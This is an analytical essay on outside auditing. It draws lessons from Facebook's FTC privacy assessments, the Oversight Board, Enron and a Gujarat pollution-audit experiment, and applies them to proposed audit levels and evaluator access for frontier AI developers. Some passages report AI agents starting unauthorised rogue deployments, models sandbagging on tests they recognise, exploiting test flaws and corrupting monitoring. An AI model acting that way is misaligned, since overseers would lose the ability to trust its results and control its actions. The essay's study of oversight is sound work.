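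Accountants call this an attestation. Gray quotes a security expert who compares a similar certificate to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar and the certifier confirms that he cleared it. Another expert uses passwords to explain how an assessment differs from an audit. An assessor checks that the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, whereas an auditor tries to set up an account with a weak one. Google's assessments under a similar order covered seven points, including whether the company had a written privacy programme and employees working on it.

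PwC found one weakness at Facebook. Facebook had given phone makers access to detailed user data so they could build Facebook features into their devices. In 2013 PwC tested the arrangements with Microsoft and the maker of the BlackBerry and found "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether its partners followed its data rules, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018). The public learned of this five years later, from a letter Facebook sent to Senator Ron Wyden.

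Facebook was allowed to change its own controls. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) reports that for the next two assessments, the company replaced the control PwC had questioned with one that required device makers to agree to Facebook's data policy. PwC found no exceptions when it tested this, because the new control required only a signed agreement.

The best-known failure concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the personal data of 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz app. Most of the harvesting happened before February 2015, but Facebook learned of it in late 2015. PwC's next assessment, which covered the two years to February 2017, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy. MIT Technology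 Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook’s practices were A-OK* notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica.

PwC may have done everything its professional standards required. Those standards require only a "reasonable basis" for an assessor's conclusion, and in practice written policies often count as evidence, according to MLex. PwC's 2013 warning also reached the FTC, which let Facebook go on sharing data with device makers. But the assessment process gave the regulator little direct contact with the assessor. When the FTC asked in 2015 how PwC had treated companies that Facebook had bought, PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, its client, to forward to the FTC. The assessment had excluded acquired companies that still operated independently.

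Google's record was similar. PwC reported in 2012 that Google had set up a comprehensive privacy programme. The FTC sued Google within a year of its settlement because of a Wall Street Journal report that the company had bypassed privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. In both cases journalists found what the assessments had missed. Vladeck told MLex in 2019 that, given what the FTC had since learned, "we probably would write them differently".

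An AI developer's safety framework has the same weakness as Facebook's list of controls, because the company writes it and can revise it. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic was following its current policy could have reported full compliance before and after the company dropped its pledge to pause. That finding would be accurate but misleading to a reader who didn't know about the revision.

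### Facebook under stricter terms

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order. The new order took effect in 2020 and changed the assessor's position in several ways, described by the FTC (2019):

- The assessor has to gather, sample and test evidence itself, and can't rely mainly on what managers assert.
- The FTC can approve or remove the assessor.
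- The assessor reports every quarter to a privacy committee of independent directors.
- Facebook may not misrepresent anything to the assessor.
- The privacy programme covers WhatsApp and Instagram as well as Facebook.

The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment, which covered the six months to April 2021. The firm concluded that the main foundations were in place but that "substantial additional work is required" (Swift, 2021, *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*). Facebook's chief privacy officer answered that the report served the order's purpose by identifying gaps that the company could close.

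PwC's first assessment is a useful comparison because it also covered roughly the first six months of a new programme. PwC called the controls effective, with a caveat about device makers, while Protiviti reported substantial shortfalls. The stricter terms probably account for part of this difference. But the second order also demanded much more of Facebook, which gave it more requirements to miss, and any assessor hired after Cambridge Analytica knew that people would blame it for a mistake.

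The public still learned little, because Facebook and the FTC redacted the specific gaps and the number of privacy staff from the released version. Swift explains that under a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, the FTC has to accept a company's view of what information is confidential unless it can show that the company doesn't treat that information as confidential. An honest finding can therefore reach the regulator and the board without reaching users.

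In 2023 the FTC cited the assessor's findings when it accused Meta, formerly Facebook, of failing to comply fully with the 2020 order. It proposed to bar Meta from launching new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. Meta (2024) replied that it had "more than satisfied" the order's requirements for its programme. In April 2026 the two sides were still in court over the FTC's power to reopen the case, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Even with a legal order and a critical assessor, the FTC had spent three years without getting the change it wanted.

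### Confidential verdicts

Technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 to set principles for how companies respond when governments demand user data or censorship. Its approach is gentler than that of EU law, which now requires yearly audits of the largest platforms, while GNI membership is voluntary. Accredited assessors visit each member every two to three years to review its policies, interview employees and study particular cases. They send a confidential report to GNI's board, which includes companies as well as the other groups and decides the outcome.

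According to *The Assessment Toolkit*, the Global Network Initiative's board decides whether a company is "making a good faith effort" to follow the initiative's principles, with improvement over time. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo passed in the first round, published in January 2014. Those three passed again in the second round, along with Facebook and LinkedIn. The 2021/22 round covered eleven companies, including Meta, Google and Vodafone, and the board again found good-faith efforts, so all 19 assessments in these three rounds were passes.

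These companies may well have deserved to pass, because those that volunteer for assessment are likely to be better than average. But a company can try in good faith and still hand over data it should have protected, so passing is weak evidence of good results. The Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) also acknowledges that companies withheld some information from assessors as privileged communication with their lawyers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had left GNI in October 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance, arguing that members could not speak openly about what the government had forced them to do.

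The confidential process gave human rights groups a regular chance to weigh in on cases that companies would never have discussed in public, and the board attached recommendations to its verdicts. Developers could use a similar forum to compare near misses, but it would be a poor basis for telling the public that a model is safe. Developers could also invoke legal privilege in the same way, since companies often ask a law firm to investigate an incident. An auditor therefore needs an agreement beforehand on which of the law firm's records it can see.

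### Outsiders who can only advise

Some outside checks have produced frank criticism but given companies little reason to act on it. In May 2018, under pressure from civil rights groups and members of Congress, Facebook commissioned Laura Murphy, a former director of the American Civil Liberties Union's Washington office, to audit its effect on civil rights. Murphy and lawyers from the firm Relman Colfax published two progress reports, followed by a final report in July 2020.

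Facebook paid for the audit and chose Murphy to lead it, yet the final report was severe. It called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights", particularly leaving up President Donald Trump's posts about postal voting. Murphy had spent decades in the civil rights movement, and a soft report would have hurt her standing there more than another contract with Facebook could have helped her. The auditors also published during an advertising boycott over hate speech, so readers would have noticed if the report had avoided the subject.

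The audit had some effect. Facebook created a senior post for civil rights and, during the two-year audit, tightened its rules on white nationalism and on discriminatory housing and job advertisements. It is hard to credit the audit with all of these changes, because those to advertising were also part of a legal settlement. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, said Facebook would not make every change the auditors wanted, and they had no power to force it to.

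An AI developer could commission something similar without waiting for technical standards, for example to examine how managers treat warnings from staff. But the auditor's reputation would have to depend on people other than the client. Such an auditor may be hard to find because AI safety is a small field, and many experts have friends or former colleagues at the developers or may later work for them.

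Twitter's Trust and Safety Council had even less protection. Twitter set it up in 2016 to get advice from outside groups on harassment, child safety and suicide prevention. It grew to about 100 members, who were volunteers with no power over decisions. On 12 December 2022, six weeks after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dissolved the council by email, less than an hour before members were due to meet company staff. Three members had resigned publicly a few days earlier, saying that users' safety was declining. A council like this can give a company knowledge its staff lack, but the owner can close it when they no longer want the advice.

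### The Oversight Board

Meta designed the Oversight Board to be harder to abolish. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022, so it could not take the money back after an unwelcome decision. Trustees manage the board's budget, and Meta can't dismiss a member for a ruling. Meta still decides whether to provide more money when the existing funding runs out.

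The board's rulings on particular posts are binding unless they would break the law, but its policy recommendations are only advice. In 2023 it ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him, so the company kept control of the decision that mattered more for future posts.

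By the end of 2024, the Oversight Board had made 317 recommendations. According to its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, Meta had implemented, was implementing or described as work it already did 74% of them. The last category requires no change. In Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) writes that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025. Its appendix sorts the ones Meta was still tracking.

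| Type of recommendation | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 49 | 17 | 2 |

Of these 89 recommendations, Meta classed 24% as complete and 55% as in progress. The share of completed ones is low partly because recommendations that Meta finished in earlier years no longer appear in the count. Meta also assigns the labels itself. An outsider would need to see the product before and after to know whether a "complete" recommendation had changed anything.

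Meta can also change its rules without asking the board. In January 2025 it ended its US fact-checking programme, removed some restrictions on insults against women and gay people, and stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations. Mark Zuckerberg said the old system had made too many mistakes, but the company gave no data on error rates, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Three months later the board criticised the changes as hasty and made 17 recommendations about them. In Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025), the campaigner Jan Penfrat argues that effective oversight would need a much larger and faster body with power over how the platforms work.

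Meta's Oversight Board has won some useful disclosures, and its opinions give reasons that others can criticise, but it depends on Meta for facts. In 2021 it complained that the company had not been "fully forthcoming" about cross-check, the programme that delayed enforcement against prominent users. The board's funding arrangement would suit AI developers better than its casework. A trust could protect an outside reviewer's budget, but a developer makes only a few major release decisions a year, and a ruling months after a release can't undo the harm, so the reviewer's binding power would have to apply before release.

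### Auditors who depend on the client

Financial auditing has much more settled standards than AI testing, but it still failed badly at Enron. The energy company collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts for years. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and early in 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters.

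Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had about 85,000 employees worldwide and a great deal to lose, but the partners who handled Enron had far more at stake in that one client than the firm as a whole did. Their position weakens the argument, made by defenders of private auditing, that a firm won't risk its reputation for one client. After staff destroyed Enron documents, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen had already stopped auditing.

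Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. It also restricted the consulting that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. It moved the choice of auditor from managers to the board's audit committee, but companies still pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

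There is some evidence that inspections help. Some foreign governments have refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms in their countries. Lamoreaux, in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), compared auditors that inspectors could and couldn't visit, all with foreign clients listed in the United States. The first group issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give. Inspectors also still find many deficient audits. In 2023 they found that the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on at least one point in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. They concentrate on riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

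Brundage and colleagues want governments to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The PCAOB started with the accounting profession's existing auditing standards and had thousands of audits to compare. An AI equivalent would have to develop standards while it inspected, with perhaps a dozen companies to learn from. It could still check whether an auditor had seen the evidence it claimed to rely on, because that doesn't require a finished standard.

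### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the existing system, each high-polluting plant hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to measure its emissions three times a year and report to the regulator.

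This system already had rules that reformers often recommend. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

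The sample consisted of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned 233 of them at random to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
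3. Independent engineers returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the engineers would visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

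To measure auditors' honesty under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants still using it, without telling the auditors. Of the auditors' readings, 29% falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Many of these were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a much lower reading. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report false compliance, a fall of about 80%.

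Nine audit firms worked under both systems at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported more honestly at plants in the new system than at plants that paid them directly. Duflo and colleagues could therefore rule out that the new system had simply attracted more honest firms.

A separate pollution survey, about six months after the last audits, found that average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely plants' readings vary.) Better information changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator was likely to act on it. Emissions fell most among the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, including cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

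Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't establish how much each contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, an auditor paid a higher fee could still take a bribe if no one repeated the readings, and repeat readings would do less if lenient auditors still got more work. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

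### What went with honest findings

| Check | Could the company replace the examiner or change the test? | Where the evidence came from | What the examiner reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC at Facebook | Yes, it could change the controls | Managers' assertions, documents and interviews | Effective controls, with one early caveat |
| Protiviti at Facebook | The regulator could also remove the examiner | The assessor's own tests | Substantial gaps |
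| GNI | It could leave the scheme | Interviews, policies and selected cases | Good faith in all three rounds described here |
| Civil rights audit | Yes, in principle | Interviews, policies and outside groups | Severe criticism |
| Oversight Board | No, but it could change its rules | Meta's answers, public comments and experts | Frequent criticism |
| Andersen at Enron | Yes | The client's accounts | Approval |
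| Gujarat, new system | No | Measurements that others might repeat | Far fewer false passes |

In these cases, who paid the examiner mattered less than whether the examiner could lose future income over an unwelcome finding. Facebook or Meta paid for both the civil rights audit and the Oversight Board, and both criticised the company. Murphy had a reputation elsewhere to protect, and the board was funded through a trust. Enron, by contrast, could immediately punish its auditor for objecting. This comparison rests on a few cases that people remember because they went notably well or badly, so the Gujarat experiment deserves more weight than the rest of the table.

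Repeat checks have the best support, from the Gujarat experiment and from the research on PCAOB inspections. They would suit the part of an AI audit that covers questions with definite answers, such as whether monitoring was on during a test, which version of a model the testers received and when an executive approved the release. A second auditor could check a sample of the answers, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated a sample of readings.

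Other questions have no such answer yet. Two competent engineers checking a numerical pollution limit with the same equipment should get similar readings, but two competent evaluators may disagree about how dangerous an AI model is, because the result depends on how skilfully each gets it to perform. If an audit scheme paid evaluators for agreeing with each other, they might learn to copy the usual method and stop looking for unusual dangers. According to Stanford HAI, Deb Raji, who researches AI audits, listed the lack of standard procedures among the obstacles auditors face, along with retaliation and the weak accountability of the companies they examine.

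Random assignment also works less well with few participants. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year for hundreds of broadly similar plants. Only a few organisations can test the most advanced models, and some of them specialise in one kind of danger, so a lottery could assign a biology expert to judge a company's defences against hackers. A regulator or an independent fund, rather than the developer, could still choose the auditor and set the fee.

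## Designing an audit of an AI developer

Whoever chooses an auditor must also decide what the auditor will examine. Most outside work on AI safety has consisted of testing models. Auditing a company is a larger job because much of the danger depends on how staff use a model and what they do with test results.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

When a developer asks outside testers whether a new model can write working attack code, the testers give the model tasks and report how many it completed. Readers can't learn from that report whether the developer will release the version tested, whether an executive overruled the safety staff, or whether employees have been using a stronger model for months. An auditor would have to answer those questions from records, logs and interviews.

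Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a claim that staff finished a test before a release. Evaluation means measuring or analysing how something works, and can apply to a company's decisions as well as to a model.

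The proposal's lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an organisation that former OpenAI employees founded to set standards for AI audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. The proposal covers developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. It mostly leaves aside models with public weights, which outsiders can examine without permission.

### Beyond released products

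An auditor can be right about one system and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens:

- The auditor examines the main product, but the company also runs research models, special versions for customers and internal tools with wider permissions.
- The auditor tests a model with one set of filters and tools, and staff later relax a filter or connect a new tool.
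- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when software links many of its actions together.
- The public service is well defended, but the computers that store the model's weights are not. Thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two leading developers.

An auditor examines the company's models and the systems around them, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and how. The auditor checks hardware because every training run uses processors. If a company can't account for a large block of computing time, it may have trained or run a model that it hasn't mentioned.

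The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and harm from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. It would not cover slower social changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. According to the proposal's comparison, developers' own policies fully cover only information security and partly cover the other three risks. An auditor who measured a company only against its own policy would therefore miss some of the dangers. PwC's assessments of Facebook had a similar limitation, because they depended on controls that Facebook had written.

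### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit can take three weeks or several years, and the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to make clear to readers how much confidence each audit justifies. Auditors at AAL-1 see the system through an API, a software connection for sending it requests.

| Level | What the auditors can examine | Duration | What they can detect | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
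| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through an API, its written reasoning, an organisation chart and some internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, practice that differs from the documents, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the internal workings of key models, samples of logs, computing records, safety cases, decision records, and staff in several departments | Several months or more | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, and departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, undisclosed training runs, and sophisticated fraud |
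| AAL-3, high | The full workings of all models, training data, any decision, and internal messages about safety | Several years | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

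At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by rerunning a sample of the company's tests and confirming that the model they examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, they follow major decisions as staff make them, and their certification weakens automatically when something important changes. AAL-4 is for parties that expect each other to cheat, such as the United States and China if they agreed on common safety rules.

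The level describes confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whether that conclusion is favorable or unfavorable to the company. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. If a company advertised "an AAL-2 audit" without publishing the conclusion, customers would learn only how thorough the audit was.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. The largest developers can afford these prices, so secrecy and the shortage of qualified people are more serious obstacles.

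The proposal allows the audited company to pay its auditor at AAL-1 and AAL-2, and requires someone else to pay from AAL-3 upwards. At AAL-2 it asks for waiting periods between jobs, auditors with several sources of income, and published terms. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this may be too lenient. Auditors there misreported simple pollution readings when the plants chose and paid them, and AAL-1 and AAL-2 auditors have to make judgements that are much easier to distort than those readings. An independent fund could pay for audits at these two levels before the technology needed for the higher levels is available.

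### The level that existing assessments reach

Existing assessments reached AAL-1 at best when the proposal appeared in January 2026. Most evaluators had only the same access as any customer, which is less than AAL-1 requires. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the co-authors work at METR, so this isn't an independent judgement. But AAL-1 is a modest claim, and some other professions wouldn't call such a review an audit.

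They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They expected AAL-2 to become practical in the first half of 2026, if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets and evaluators agreed on methods. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with large investments. These dates were guesses about methods that nobody had yet tried on a whole company.

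### What deeper access costs in security

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels, each with its own benefits and security risks.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What it adds | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | Send requests and read answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning and with filters switched off | Finds obvious dangers before release | An evaluator misuses a version that never refuses |
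| Grey box | See the probabilities behind each word, observe some internal activity, and train the model further on chosen data | Measures abilities more accurately and draws out hidden ones | The evaluator works out the model's size and design, or leaks ways around its filters |
| White box | See and change all the internal calculations, and control how further training works | Gives the best chance of finding hidden behaviour or deliberate underperformance | The evaluator reconstructs parts of the model, possibly including its weights |

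A company can reduce these risks without refusing access. It can limit evaluators' time and access, as it would for internal auditors, and let them study a model's internal activity through an API, which keeps the weights on its servers. Newer methods let an evaluator test a model without seeing it or revealing the test to the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one of these methods, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

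Evaluators also need information and time. At the lowest level of disclosure, a company only asserts that its own tests agree with the evaluator's, as OpenAI did with METR. At the highest, it hands over full reports and transcripts, which may include details about dangerous pathogens. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. A longer evaluation may delay the release, and the company may change the model while it is being tested.

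Charnock and colleagues combine these choices into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. These apply to tests of a model and are separate from the AALs for audits of a company. AL1 offers black-box access and limited information, AL2 grey-box access and substantial information, and AL3 white-box access and comprehensive information. They think developers could provide AL2 now, because it is unlikely to create significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator was known to have had white-box access to a leading closed model, so the evidence that developers can manage its security risks comes mostly from other industries.

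Much of a company audit doesn't need the riskiest access. To check whether an executive approved a release before the test report arrived, an auditor can read two dated documents. The auditor needs deeper access to the model when they doubt the test result itself, for example because the model may have recognised the test and deliberately done badly.

### AEF-1's conditions for an evaluation

The AI Evaluator Forum published a standard called AEF-1 in 2025 to set "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues describe its conditions on access:

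1. Evaluators must have enough technical access to assess the particular characteristics they are evaluating.
2. They should receive the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions given to the model, where it is relevant.
3. They should also receive relevant information about the training process and data, the company's earlier test results and known weaknesses.
4. If customers will be able to train the model further, evaluators should be able to do so too.

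These conditions depend on the claim under test, so evaluators of a simple chatbot don't have to demand its weights. But companies and evaluators can disagree about how much access is "enough". A company could say that a week of black-box testing is enough, and an evaluator who disagrees may have to accept the terms or lose the job. Shared conditions still help, because each evaluator can point to them instead of negotiating a contract from scratch.

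### The developers' position

Developers generally welcome outside testers but want to keep control of what the testers see. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, describes three uses for outsiders. They can confirm the company's work by repeating tests or checking its reasoning. They can test the model with their own methods, including attacks on its safeguards. They can also supply expertise the company lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons, though in that role they help the internal team more than they check it.

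The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments complement internal safety work but do not replace it, and few advocates of auditing would disagree. The dispute is over access, which the forum wants to limit to the minimum information necessary, with developers deciding when to engage assessors and how deeply. A company can reasonably judge what a tester needs to measure a model's knowledge of chemistry, but it is much less suited to judge what an auditor needs to find out whether its managers hid a bad result. The forum itself warns that documents describe how safeguards are meant to work rather than how they perform in use, which is a good reason to let auditors look beyond the documents.

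OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives examples of outside checks on its models. For GPT-5, outside groups ran their own tests on early versions, some with fewer safeguards, and several could read the model's reasoning. For gpt-oss, a model with public weights, OpenAI trained versions to be as dangerous as possible, which few outsiders have the computing power to do. It therefore asked outsiders to review its methods, changed some methods in response, and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says payment never depends on the result.

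In the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, assessors must submit their work for written approval before publishing it. Confidential information includes the output of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has allowed several critical details to appear. But a company that can refuse publication can influence what assessors write even if it never refuses, because they know they will need its approval.

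In its later guidance, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI concentrates on the quality of the tests. It asks evaluators to state the claim they are testing, the exact system, the tools and software around it, the computing budget, and how they looked for misleading results. These details can greatly change a finding. In one set of hacking tests, the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models process, and performance improved by up to 59%. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR excluded cases in which the model had exploited flaws in the test.

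An auditor could use this guidance to judge a company's own test reports. But it doesn't cover who chooses the evaluator, what happens when the company disagrees with the result, or whether managers acted on it. OpenAI also leaves open how outsiders should test whether a model is inclined to misbehave, as opposed to whether it can.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer to an audit of companies. It examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information on how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of releases, so a company can't avoid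 scrutiny by keeping a model internal.

METR asked whether agents had the means to do harm, a motive to attempt it and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR expected this protection to weaken substantially within months. The attack on Hugging Face that July only partly fits this warning, because OpenAI's staff had started the agents, although nobody had authorised what the agents did next.

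METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could have details removed or made anonymous. It had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which gave METR more editorial freedom than contracts that require such approval. METR sent a draft a week before publication, as notice, and made minor changes in response to comments.

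Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave without public notice, so the public would not have known if one had withdrawn after reading an unfavourable private report. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the terms and some of its decisions in writing the report. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies, but it stands by its conclusions.

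METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, including this one and the later Hugging Face investigation. It examined more of each company than AAL-1 requires, but depended heavily on information the companies shared, so this assessment was probably closer to AAL-1 than AAL-2.

### Checking 5,000 internal deployments

Suppose a developer claims that every model its employees use passed a risk review first. Its register lists 5,000 internal deployments, each a case where staff used a version of a model. An auditor picks 300 at random, compares the date of each review with the date of first use, and finds that every review came first.

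Some deployments may still have skipped the review. If a share *p* of them did, the chance that a sample of 300 includes none of them is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%, or some 50 deployments. (An exact calculation, which allows for drawing each deployment only once, gives 48.) Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick estimate of the bound on the rate.

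The calculation is valid only if every deployment had the same chance of selection. If the company picks the 300 deployments, it can pick ones that passed.

| Deployments that skipped review | Chance that a random sample of 300 misses them all | Chance if the company picks 300 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 100% |
| 10 | 54% | 100% |
| 50 | 4% | 100% |
| 4,700 | Practically zero | 100% |

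In the last row, only 300 of the company's deployments passed a review, but the auditor still sees a perfect record. This can happen even if the company is honest. A helpful manager might send the files that were easiest to find, which would probably come from the best-organised teams.

Even a random sample would probably miss a single deployment that skipped review, and that deployment might involve the company's most dangerous model. To be 95% sure of finding it, the auditor would have to check 4,750 of the 5,000 deployments. Software can compare dates for all of them, which would leave people free to judge whether the reviews were any good.

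If each check needs a person, the auditor can divide the work by risk. Suppose 120 deployments involve the most capable models or the widest permissions. The auditor could check all 120 and draw the other 180 at random from the remaining 4,880. If none of those 180 failed, the upper bound on failures in the lower-risk group would be about 80 deployments. That is higher than before, but the auditor would have checked every high-risk deployment.

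A random sample from the register also misses deployments that nobody registered. AAL-2 auditors assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them, though they can compare the register with computing records. At AAL-3 they would have continuous monitoring and a full account of computing use, so they could look for models running outside the register. AAL-4 adds hardware checks and logs that reveal tampering, in case the company has falsified the computing records too.

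The auditor and the company also have to agree on what counts as a deployment. The unreleased research model in the Hugging Face attack was running in a test, so a register of tools for employees might have left it out. Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India also raised the question of whether a test counts as a deployment.

### Where standards are missing

AI auditors have few standards to work from, and most of those under development concern tests of models. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed a high-level standard for testing AI. It is not expected to prescribe particular methods, because methods change too fast. In its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI.

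Governments are also cooperating on methods. NAAIMES (2026), a network that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, issued its first guidance for outside evaluators in July. The guidance doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents or the interpretation of results, which are among the hardest parts of an evaluation. According to UK AISI, members were still discussing how to evaluate agents when they met in Seoul.

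In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says it wants its own playbook to inform shared standards. Developers' advice is useful because they know a lot about how tests go wrong. But they also have an interest in standards that their models can meet, so evaluators and governments need enough expertise of their own to disagree with them.

Auditors who examine a company's decisions have even fewer standards to apply. There are no settled rules on how independent a safety team should be, how much unexplained computing time is too much, or what evidence is enough to restart a test after an incident. Brundage and colleagues recommend a programme to accredit auditors, but accreditation can't determine what standards a developer should meet. Until those standards exist, an auditor can at least compare the company's current policy with its previous version and with other developers'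 policies, and report where it is weaker.

### What an audit cannot establish

No test can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Evaluators may not have found the right method, or may have stopped before performance levelled off. OpenAI says they should report the result as a lower bound in that case. An auditor can confirm that testers made a serious attempt, but can't rule out that an attacker with more time would succeed.

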